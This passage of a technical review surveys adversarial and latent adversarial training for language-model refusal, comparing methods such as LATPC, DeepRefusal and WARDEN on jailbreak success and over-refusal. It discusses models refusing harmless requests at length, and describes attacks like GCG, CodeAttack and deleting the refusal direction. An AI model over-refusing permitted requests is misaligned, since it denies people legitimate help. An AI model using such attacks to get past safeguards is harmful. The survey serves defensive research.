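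Such a rule selects easy pairs but can also select difficult prompts. A prompt drops out if the model always refuses it perfectly, since every response scores 5, or if the model always complies, since no response is good enough. The remaining prompts are those on which the model's responses vary, much like the pool of jailbreaks that Gupta and colleagues started from. A developer could therefore filter out every hard pair and still concentrate training on attacks that sometimes work. The rule is less strict than theirs, since it would also accept a pair of responses scoring 5 and 4.

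The most direct evidence on refusals concerns target responses that are improbable under the model. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model with DPO, comparing human-written refusals with refusals the model itself produced when a system prompt told it to refuse as the preferred responses. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

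The report gives no figures for this comparison, and the human refusals came from a curated collection, so they may also have been more repetitive. Still, the result suggests that training on refusals in unfamiliar words can cause over-refusal even when the requests are easy to recognise as harmful. DPO's weight does not prevent this at the start of training, because it is 0.50 for every pair and improbable responses usually have larger gradients. Rewriting the human refusals in the model's own style, with the prompts unchanged, would show whether the unfamiliar wording caused the over-refusal.

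## Image classifiers trained on their hardest examples

The disagreement over whether to keep or drop the hardest preference pairs resembles an older one in image classification, where researchers have argued since at least 2020 about whether to give hard images more or less weight. Their experiments are better controlled than most of those on refusal, but the way they count errors hides mistakes like over-refusal.

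### Training on worst-case images

An image classifier can fail when an attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The standard form of adversarial training uses such altered images in place of the originals:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label and δᵢ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images. The limit ε is usually 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. Other researchers have since applied the same formula to a language model's internal activations.

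Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so programs approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image slightly to raise the loss, moves it back inside the limit if the change went too far, and repeats this about ten times. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack.

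In this training, the program has already altered every image to be as hard for the model as it could make it. Researchers disagreed about whether to put extra weight on the images that are easiest to attack. In real datasets, some of these images lie near the boundary between two classes and help the model learn where that boundary should be. Others are ambiguous or mislabelled, and the model can only memorize them.

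### More weight near the boundary

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argued for giving hard examples more weight. They found that networks large enough to fit every unaltered training image could not fit all the altered ones in 100 passes through the data, and concluded that training should use this limited capacity for the images that matter most. As training goes on, more images resist attack, and these easy images increasingly dominate the average.

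Their method counts the attack steps, κ out of K, for which the model still classifies the image correctly. The weight is

w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

and the program then rescales the weights within each batch. With K = 10 and λ = −1, an image that the model misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.88 for an image that lasts three steps, 0.12 for one that lasts five, and 0.000006 for one that survives all ten. The rule therefore comes close to hard-example mining, since it practically removes the easiest images. It starts only after an initial period with equal weights, because the step counts mean little until the model has learned something.

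In the first results, robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.92% to 85.75%.

The gain disappeared under better attacks. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the model's class scores by 10 before computing the loss that guides PGD. This leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged but gives the attack a stronger gradient to follow. Robust accuracy at the end of training fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against a model with ordinary adversarial training. The weights had evidently made the gradient less useful to the standard attack, a problem known as gradient masking, which accounted for much of the apparent robustness.

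Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, compared several weighting rules on one network. They used PGD and AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The margin weights in the table favour images whose correct class scores barely higher than the closest other class, or lower. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that learns from the unaltered image and separately penalises any difference between the model's predictions before and after the attack. All figures are percentages.

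| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.17 | 54.45 | 51.90 |
| With geometry-aware weights | 85.24 | 57.09 | 42.29 |
| With margin weights | 84.83 | 58.86 | 47.10 |
| With vulnerability-aware weights | 87.13 | 59.82 | 51.94 |
| TRADES | 85.20 | 54.81 | 53.09 |
| TRADES with vulnerability-aware weights | 84.95 | 57.56 | 54.55 |

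All three rules improve on ordinary adversarial training against PGD, the attack used in training, but none improves on it meaningfully against AutoAttack.

The vulnerability-aware rule, which Fakorede and colleagues propose, at least avoids the collapse. Its weight is

w = α · exp(−γp) · D + β

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class of the unaltered image, and D measures how far the attack changes the model's prediction. For ordinary adversarial training they set α to 7, γ to 10 and β to 0.007. If D is 1, an image with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.054 and one with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.008, nearly all of it from β. The hard image counts about seven times as much, but the easy one still counts. Fakorede and colleagues suggest that the earlier rules did badly because they relied too heavily on vulnerable images. In a test on a smaller network, weights based on p alone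 raised robust accuracy against PGD from 51.58% to 54.50% but lowered it against AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%.

The 1.5-point gain against AutoAttack with TRADES may not come from giving hard images more weight at all. In that run, β was 1.6 and a separate constant multiplied the whole penalty by 5, so every image's penalty had a weight of at least 8, compared with 6 in the TRADES run without the new weights. The new rule therefore increased the penalty on every image as well as shifting it towards hard ones. A TRADES run with a uniformly larger penalty would show whether the shift matters.

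Developers who mine jailbreaks from one family of attacks run the same risk if they also test on that family.

### Overfitting to hard images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reached the opposite conclusion about weighting. They wanted to explain why robust accuracy on test images often falls late in adversarial training while it keeps rising on the training images. They ranked the training images by their average loss under attack throughout training, then trained new models on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class.

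Test performance did not decline during adversarial training on the easiest images. It declined on random images, and training failed altogether on the hardest ones. Ordinary training on the same number of hard, unaltered images still gave reasonable accuracy, so the images themselves were not useless.

When Liu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the model fitted the easy images first. Its loss on the hardest groups fell fastest late in training, when its error on attacked test images also began to rise. This timing is only suggestive, because the learning rate also drops late in training, but it agrees with the results from the subsets.

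They also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression. In their model, images of each class vary around a centre, and examples are hard when the centres of the two classes lie close together. Suppose the training examples come from group l, and let r_k be the distance of group k's centres from the midpoint between the classes. The expected error under attack is

error = Σₖ pₖ · P(Z > r_k · g(r_l) − ε)

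where pₖ is the share of test examples from group k, Z is a standard normal variable, and g(r_l) measures how well the learned direction matches the true one. Easier training examples give a larger g. Take a single test group with r_k = 3, and suppose g is 0.9 after easy training and 0.5 after hard training. Without an attack, the error rates are 0.3% and 6.7%. With ε = 1 they are 4.5% and 30.9%. An attack makes the poorer direction far more costly.

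In this model, hard examples are less informative because they have the same noise and a weaker signal. That describes a blurry photograph better than a jailbreak. A role-play that hides a request for help with fraud may be clear to a human reader, and a language model may fail on it only because it has seen few prompts like it.

Liu and colleagues then tried weighting each image in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the correct class under attack, so that hard images counted less. In a faster form of adversarial training, this raised robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Replacing the fixed labels with a blend of the label and the model's own past predictions reached 51.17%. They don't recommend discarding hard images, though, because when they added training images from easiest to hardest, models could benefit from the extra data if training stopped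 early enough.

### Memorised labels and softer targets

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, explain the overfitting by memorisation. Their argument begins with two points that belong to the same class and a linear classifier that gets both right. The hard point lies at distance d₁ from the boundary and the easy one at a larger distance d₂. The size of a point's gradient, and so its pull on the classifier, is

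(1 − σ(distance)) · ‖x‖

where σ is the logistic function and ‖x‖ is the length of the input. An attack of size ε moves each point that much closer to the boundary. Suppose d₁ = 1, d₂ = 4, ε = 1 and the inputs have equal length. The factor 1 − σ rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard point and from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy one, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap grows in this way under fairly mild conditions, one of which is that ε is less than the average of the two distances.

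This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the same example the hard point's pull falls from 15 times the easy point's to about 11 times, so its share of the total shrinks. The measurements on real networks are more convincing. As Lee and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 8/255, the average error on the 10,000 hardest training images grew substantially, while the error on the 10,000 easiest changed little.

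One test for memorisation compared a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a model trained without the 5,000 hardest. Under attack, the first model classified up to 100% of those 5,000 images correctly and the second classified 0%. A model trained without the easiest 5,000 still classified many of them correctly. Some of this difference follows from how the images were selected, since images that models keep getting wrong during training are likely to be misclassified when left out. A second experiment avoided that problem by replacing correct labels with random ones. Doing this to the 5,000 hardest images hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, whereas doing it to the 5,000 easiest lowered it. The correct labels of the hard images therefore appear to have taught the model little about resisting attacks.

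They then removed images from the training set. The first three rows of the table compare training on all the images with training without the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest. The last three rows show changes that Lee and colleagues made at epoch 90 of a normal run. Robust accuracy is measured against a strong attack related to AutoAttack, and all figures are percentages.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
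|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| Hardest 10% dropped at epoch 90 | 86.44 | 52.56 |
| Equal label smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 |
| Label smoothing proportional to difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 |

Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The hard images therefore helped the model classify ordinary photographs but made it easier to attack.

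Label smoothing keeps the hard images but asks for less certainty about them. Normally the target is 100% for the correct class. Lee and colleagues' method gives each image a difficulty score s between 0 and 1 and sets the target for the correct class to

1 − (1 − λ)s

with the rest shared equally among the other classes. If λ is 0.7, the easiest image keeps a target of 100%, one of middling difficulty gets 85%, and the hardest gets 70%. The model can then reach its target on a strange image without becoming certain about it.

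This recovered nearly all the clean accuracy and gave the best robust accuracy in the table. The average amount of smoothing was the same as in the equal-smoothing run, so the 2-point difference between them comes from putting more of it on hard images. Few experiments on refusal separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of amount so cleanly. The method also helped on three other image datasets. Its benefit was smaller, about 0.5 to 1 point, when Lee and colleagues added it to three stronger forms of adversarial training.

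A similar rule for refusals would train the model to refuse with less certainty on the jailbreaks that most often succeed. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would be riskier than in image classification because a dangerous answer is usually more serious than a wrong label on a photograph. The overfitting that the rule corrects may also be rarer in refusal training. The image classifiers started from random parameters and were trained on the same images 100 times or more, whereas Gupta and colleagues started with trained language models and used each jailbreak once.

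### When only one side is under attack

In all these image experiments, the attack alters pictures from every class, and the measure is overall accuracy. The classifier may mistake hard cats for dogs and hard dogs for cats, and both count as the same kind of error. Refusal training, by contrast, often applies attacks only to harmful requests. A model can fit those by moving its decision boundary toward refusal, so its new errors can all be refusals of harmless requests. Clean accuracy would not reveal this, because it counts refusing a harmless request and answering a harmful one as the same error.

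Malware detection is a closer parallel. The writers of harmless programs have no reason to disguise them, so Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, attacked only the malicious files during training:

loss = Σ over malware of [ max over permitted changes of loss(altered file) ] + Σ over harmless files of loss(file)

A developer who mines jailbreaks and mixes them with ordinary harmless prompts is doing something very similar.

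The most robust of their detectors missed 5.9% of malware disguised by the method used in its training, compared with 99.7% for a detector without adversarial training. On undisguised files, adversarial training raised the share of harmless programs flagged from 8.2% to 11.8% and lowered the share of malware missed from 8.1% to 5.7%. These changes largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, from 91.9%. Calculated from these rates, d′, which measures how well a detector separates malware from harmless programs, is about 2.8 with or without adversarial training. The training therefore made the detector stricter on ordinary files without making it noticeably worse at telling the two apart.

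False alarms did not always rise. Training on examples from one of the four attack methods that Al-Dujaili and colleagues developed left the false alarm rate unchanged. Training on examples from an older method by other researchers lowered it by 3.9 points but raised the share of malware missed by 5.9 points. Al-Dujaili and colleagues think the older method differed because it searched for files with a high "harmless" score instead of files with a high loss. The choice of hard examples can therefore affect whether a classifier raises more false alarms or misses more malware.

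An experiment with PDF files comes closer to separating hardness from the number of examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, trained detectors to recognise malicious PDFs even after an attacker had inserted harmless content. PDFs are structured as trees, and their data had 42 main branches where an attacker could add material. Without this training, the detector wrongly flagged 0.07% of harmless files, or 2 of 2,698. After training against insertions into any one branch, it flagged 0.59%, or 16 files. Training against insertions into up to 41 branches raised this to 2.30%, or 62 files.

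The training sets for one branch and for 41 branches each contained 288,414 altered cases, and each case covered a whole range of possible insertions. Training against insertions into all 42 branches used only 6,867 cases, yet the detector still flagged 1.93% of harmless files. The strength of the permitted attack therefore seems to have mattered much more than the number of cases. Accuracy stayed at about 99% throughout, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have thought the harm negligible.

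The likely reason also applies to refusal. If an attacker can fill a malicious PDF with almost anything found in harmless ones, harmless content no longer shows that a file is safe, and the detector has to rely on whatever looks suspicious. Long role-play jailbreaks, which are also mostly harmless text, could have the same effect. Neither malware study tested harmless files that resembled disguised malware, so their false-alarm rates are closer to refusal rates on ordinary questions than to refusal rates on harmless role-plays. *WildTeaming at Scale* prevented most refusals of harmless role-plays by adding such prompts to the training data, which amounts to altering both classes, as the image studies do.

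## Training against worst-case changes to internal activations

A program can calculate which slight changes to an image's pixels hurt a classifier most, but it can't change a word slightly, so to find the worst jailbreak it has to swap whole tokens and test the results. GCG, the attack that appends gibberish, can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for one prompt. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) avoided this search by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts its tokens into. Each attack needed only ten small steps, and the whole training took about 1/299 as much computation as an earlier method that trained on GCG prompts.

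For a harmful prompt x with a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, the program looks for the change δ, within a size limit, that makes ŷ most probable. The loss is then

loss = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

The first term makes the refusal more probable despite the change, and the second makes the harmful answer less probable. The third trains the model to give a helpful answer y′ to an unaltered harmless prompt x′. Without such a term, the earlier method led to models that refused everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). A variant, CAPO, drops the third term and instead penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

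A written jailbreak is no longer a hard example once the model has learned to refuse it. Here, training searches for a new δ against the current model at every step, so each harmful prompt stays about as hard as the limit on δ's size allows, and nobody has to select hard examples. Xhonneux and colleagues let each token's embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the same kind of change deeper in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version that alters the embeddings and three later layers, with 16 search steps for each attack. LAT doesn't necessarily make refusal harder to remove. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) deleted each model's refusal direction, the main difference between its activations on harmful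 and harmless prompts. After the deletion, the version of Llama 2 7B trained with LAT refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the version without it and 38% for the version trained on altered embeddings.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, therefore trained models against deletion of the refusal direction. They found that four kinds of jailbreak all push a model's activations away from this direction, and that restoring it made the attacks largely ineffective. They also argue that deleting it approximates the worst possible change to the activations. Instead of searching for that change, their method, ReFAT, deletes the direction from the model's activations on every harmful prompt during training.

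### LATPC

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* that ReFAT treats all activation dimensions as equally important. Their method, LATPC, first looks for the dimensions that matter most to safety. It pairs 128 harmful prompts with 128 harmless ones, subtracts the harmless prompt's last-token activation from the harmful prompt's in each pair, and keeps the 30% of dimensions where this difference varies least across pairs.

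Suppose one dimension differs by 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 in three pairs, and another by −1, 2 and 5. Both average 2, but LATPC ranks the first higher because its differences are more consistent. Consistency is an imperfect test of importance, since a dimension that always differs by 0.01 is also consistent but carries almost no information about harm.

LATPC then simulates a jailbreak by shifting the activations of harmful prompts:

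altered activation = activation − λ · mask · average difference

The mask is 1 for the chosen dimensions and 0 for the rest. Yi and colleagues set λ to 0.6, so a chosen dimension with an average difference of 2 falls by 1.2. The model learns to refuse harmful prompts despite this shift, while a separate loss term trains it to answer unaltered harmless prompts. The training data had 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, plus 128 borderline harmless ones from OR-Bench.

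The shift may cause over-refusal because it moves the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. Suppose that on some dimension ordinary harmless prompts average 0, borderline harmless prompts 3 and harmful prompts 10. If the shift moves the harmful prompts to 4, training teaches the model to refuse at 4, close to the borderline prompts at 3. Other dimensions may still separate harmful prompts from borderline ones, but Yi and colleagues' plots suggest that they do so imperfectly. Borderline harmless prompts lay near ordinary harmless ones before training, but between those and the harmful prompts afterwards.

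LATPC's calibration tries to undo this while the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability P that a prompt is a harmless one the model would wrongly refuse, rather than an ordinary harmless one:

P = σ(W · H + b)

Here H is the activation, W and b are the classifier's parameters, and σ is the logistic function. If P is above a threshold P₀ near zero, the program moves H along the direction of W by

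shift = (σ⁻¹(P₀) − W · H − b) / ‖W‖

which is just enough to bring P down to P₀. If W · H + b is 1.5, ‖W‖ is 2 and P₀ is 0.01, P starts at 0.82 and the shift is (−4.6 − 1.5) / 2, or about −3.

The next table gives percentages with and without calibration. The attack is adaptive and optimises a prompt template by random search, and the over-refusal test has 130 OR-Bench prompts.

| Model | Attack success, without | Attack success, with | Over-refusal, without | Over-refusal, with |
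|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.9 | 13.8 | 52.3 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.7 | 26.4 | 83.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 33.1 |

Calibration cut over-refusal by 15 to 38 points, but all three models still over-refused far more than before training, when the rates were 10.0%, 22.5% and 13.1%. More attacks also succeeded on Mistral after calibration. This risk is expected, because Yi and colleagues trained the classifier without harmful prompts, and the rule doesn't prevent a harmful prompt from being moved towards the harmless ones. The large fall in attack success on Llama 3 is harder to explain, and another table in the paper gives 30.8% for what appears to be the same attack on the same calibrated model.

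The calibration classifier's training data also included 13 OR-Bench prompts from each category. Yi and colleagues say these prompts did not overlap with the adversarial training data, but they do not say whether they overlapped with the test data.

### Comparison with earlier methods

Yi and colleagues compared LATPC with earlier methods on Llama 3 8B. In this table, attack success is averaged over five jailbreak methods, and all figures are percentages.

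| Training | Average attack success | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Refusals, no altered activations | 29.3 | 87.4 | 18.6 |
| LAT | 25.6 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| LAT aimed at specific harmful answers | 6.1 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 22.5 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| LATPC with calibration | 6.3 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

LATPC looks best overall, but its over-refusal rate is 26.2% here and 36.2% in the calibration results. In the abstract of the journal version, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the lower figure as an improvement on ReFAT's 29.2%, a difference of four prompts out of 130. With the higher figure, LATPC would be worse than ReFAT. On Gemma, LATPC had a higher over-refusal rate than ReFAT, at 33.1% against 23.8%.

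Without calibration, LATPC refused 52.3% of the harmless prompts, more than any method in the table. Choosing the dimensions carefully therefore did not prevent over-refusal, and LATPC's good result came from the calibration.

Training on altered activations doesn't always cause more over-refusal than ordinary refusal training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 7B refused 17.5% of harmless prompts after CAT and 51.0% after ordinary refusal training. Llama 3 8B refused 28.5% after LAT and 39.5% after ordinary training, the reverse of Yi and colleagues' ranking. The methods used different training data, which could easily account for such differences.

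### Raising the strength of the change

Theory gives some reason to expect that training against larger changes makes models safer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves for a simplified linear model that an upper bound on its error under attack falls as the size limit on embedding changes grows. The proof doesn't cover harmless requests, and the paper's experiments kept the limit fixed.

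Xie and colleagues ran the closest thing to a dose–response test. Their method, DeepRefusal, deletes the refusal direction at random places during training. It picks each layer with probability p, then each token within a picked layer with the same probability, so the deletion affects about p² of all layer–token positions. They varied p on Llama 3 8B while training on the same 2,000 harmful prompts, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 borderline harmless ones. CodeAttack hides a request in computer code, and the direct attack deletes the trained model's refusal direction. All figures after the first column are percentages.

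| p | Positions affected | CodeAttack success | GCG success | Direct attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Increasing p to 0.5 made the model much safer and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. Increasing it further raised over-refusal by another 21 points, although hardly any attacks still succeeded at p = 0.5. The number of harmful prompts never changed, so these results are evidence about the strength of the training attack, not the amount of harmful data.

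Moderate strength also seems to have improved discrimination. Combining GCG success with over-refusal gives a d′ of about 0.8 at p = 0, 2.6 at p = 0.5 and 2.3 at p = 0.7. The last two values are each based on only two successful attacks, so the decline between them is uncertain. The 200 harmless test prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench, so the sweep provides little evidence about harmless role-plays.

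The pattern may also be specific to Llama 3. Xie and colleagues trained four models on the same data with no deletion and with p = 0.5. (The Llama 3 figure for p = 0.5 differs slightly from the one in the sweep.)

| Model | GCG success, no deletion | GCG success, p = 0.5 | Over-refusal, no deletion | Over-refusal, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.0 | 6.0 | 43.0 | 21.5 |
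| Mistral 7B | 40.0 | 8.0 | 36.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |

On Llama 2 and Mistral, the deletion reduced both kinds of error by a wide margin. A harder training attack can evidently make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least up to a point. Sweeps of attack strength on those two models would show whether over-refusal eventually rises there too.

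In a related experiment, *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of a change to the model's parameters instead of its activations. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on 400 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. At each step, the training program also calculates the gradient a short distance away in parameter space, to discourage large changes to the model. At a distance of 0.01, the trained model refused 12.15% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 5.48% before training, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 31.32% of the time. At the default distance of 0.05, it refused 17.23%, and attacks succeeded 27.14% of the time. The larger distance therefore lowered attack success by about 4 percentage points and raised over-refusal by about 5, but the distance doesn't measure how hard the training prompts were.

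### Extra weight on the hardest altered prompts

Even when every prompt is altered to be as hard as possible, some remain harder than others. CAT averages their losses equally. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which weights each altered prompt in a batch by its loss Lᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ / s) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ / s)

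A smaller s concentrates the weight on the hardest prompts. With losses of 1 and 3 and s = 2, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The weights always add up to 1, so WARDEN shifts weight among harmful prompts without raising their total weight.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of setting s during training with equal weighting, in 16 cases across four models and three base methods. Attack success fell in 14 of them. The share of 40 simple harmless requests that the models answered rose or stayed the same in nine cases, fell by 5 points or less in four, and fell by at least 35 points in three. On Llama 3 with CAT, the share answered fell from 100% to 65%, while attack success fell from 6.25% to zero. On Zephyr 7B with CAPO, which uses no harmless training data, the share answered fell from 97.5% to 55% with one way of setting s and to 47.5% with the other.

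Extra weight on hard examples usually didn't visibly reduce how often models answered simple requests, but sometimes it reduced this severely. Some of the variation has other causes, because two Llama 3 models trained with CAT using equal weights also differed on the same requests. The model released by CAT's developers answered 85% of them, and the one retrained by Zhang and colleagues answered 100%. The test also uses easy requests, such as "Tell me a story", so it would miss most over-refusal of borderline prompts.

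Zhang and colleagues also varied how unequal the weights could be, using CAPO on Mistral. Attack success was lowest at a moderate setting and rose when the weights became very uneven, while usefulness scores stayed fairly stable. This sweep therefore doesn't show over-refusal growing with the emphasis on hard examples, but WARDEN had caused little over-refusal on Mistral to begin with.

### Strength, missing harmless examples or too much training

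DeepRefusal's results on Llama 3 show that strength alone can raise over-refusal when the data stays the same. Over-refusal reached 49.5% even though, as Xie and colleagues write their loss, training removes the refusal direction for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. This casts doubt on the idea that over-refusal results simply from a lack of harmless prompts under the same change.

But deleting the refusal direction probably makes a harmless prompt easier to answer, so the harmless examples in this training were not hard. The equivalent training on harmless prompts would add the refusal direction and teach the model to answer anyway. None of these methods does this. They make only the harmful examples harder, as in the malware studies.

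Altering activations on both harmful and harmless prompts may still reduce over-refusal. LATPC alters them only on harmful prompts, and without calibration it left Mistral refusing 83.1% of borderline harmless requests. DeepRefusal alters them on both and left Mistral refusing 8.5%. The gap could have other causes, because the two studies used different tests and DeepRefusal trained on about four times as many borderline harmless prompts. Running DeepRefusal with the deletion on harmful prompts only, then on both kinds, would test whether including harmless prompts makes the difference.

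Harmless examples matter even without any alteration, though how much depends on the model. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that leaving XSTest out of circuit-breaker training slightly lowered the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered, but drastically lowered it for Mistral, which had learned to produce gibberish as a defence. No published experiment seems to vary the weight of the harmless term in adversarial training on embeddings or activations while measuring both kinds of error. LATPC's loss has such a weight, but Yi and colleagues report no results for different values. They varied λ, the strength of the shift, but measured only attack success and response fluency.

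Training too long is a plausible third cause, because the program keeps finding new hard cases and the loss may never settle near zero. Xhonneux and colleagues guarded against this by reducing a loss term's gradient by a factor of 1,000 once the term passed a set limit. Fu and Wang used looser limits to preserve usefulness, but CAT still lowered Mistral's win rate against a reference model from 91% to 16% on ordinary instructions. Fu and Wang didn't count how many of the worse answers were refusals.

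Over-refusal doesn't require long training, since DeepRefusal went through its data only once. Longer training could still make it worse, but none of these studies reports both attack success and over-refusal at several points in the same run. Testing checkpoints from DeepRefusal training runs at p = 0.5 and p = 1 would show whether the stronger attack causes more over-refusal from the start or only after attack success stops falling.

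## Reinforcement learning against an attacker that adapts

Altering a model's activations keeps harmful prompts hard throughout training, but users can't edit activations directly. A second language model, the attacker, can keep prompts hard using ordinary text. It rewrites requests to get past the model being trained, the defender, and learns from what works. Once the defender reliably refuses one kind of rewrite, the attacker stops earning reward for it and tends to move on to another.

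Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model as both attacker and defender. In each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a plain request and the defender answers it without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal, and these labels determine the rewards. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, trained two separate models in turn, freezing one while the other learned. Their attacker improved quickly at first, but getting past the defender became steadily harder until neither model gained much.

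### How the pass rate sets the weight

Reinforcement learning needs no target response. The model samples its own responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. Wen and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

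Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. The change is stronger when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, where a pass is a safe response to a harmful prompt or a helpful answer to a harmless one. If the defender passes with probability p, the mean reward in a large group is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A pass then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). The mean absolute advantage is

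p · √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) · √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

| Pass rate p | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Mean absolute advantage, large group | Mean absolute advantage, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none occur | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.36 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | −4.36 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | none occur | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty, whereas focal loss and DPO's weight keep rising as an example gets harder. A prompt on which every rollout fails provides no learning signal, so GRPO automatically excludes the prompts that Gupta and colleagues removed from their pool by hand. Small groups make this worse because they often miss rare passes. At a pass rate of 0.05, two thirds of groups of eight contain no pass. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also proves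 that finite groups underestimate the advantage of correct responses when the pass rate is below 0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard prompts more relative weight than they would have without it. Without the division, the mean absolute advantage is 2p(1 − p), so a prompt at p = 0.5 counts about 5 times as much as one at p = 0.05. With the division, it counts 2.3 times as much. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same contrast for the gradients. Very easy prompts get the same boost as very hard ones.

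The formula implies a conflict between the two models, because the attacker does best when the defender always fails, which leaves the defender with nothing to learn from. If the attacker is too weak, the defender always passes and again has nothing to learn from. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, saw this when they started both models without preparation. Giving the attacker a head start cut the average attack success rate against the defender on WildJailbreak from 32% to 22%, but the gain is uncertain because results without the head start varied widely across three runs.

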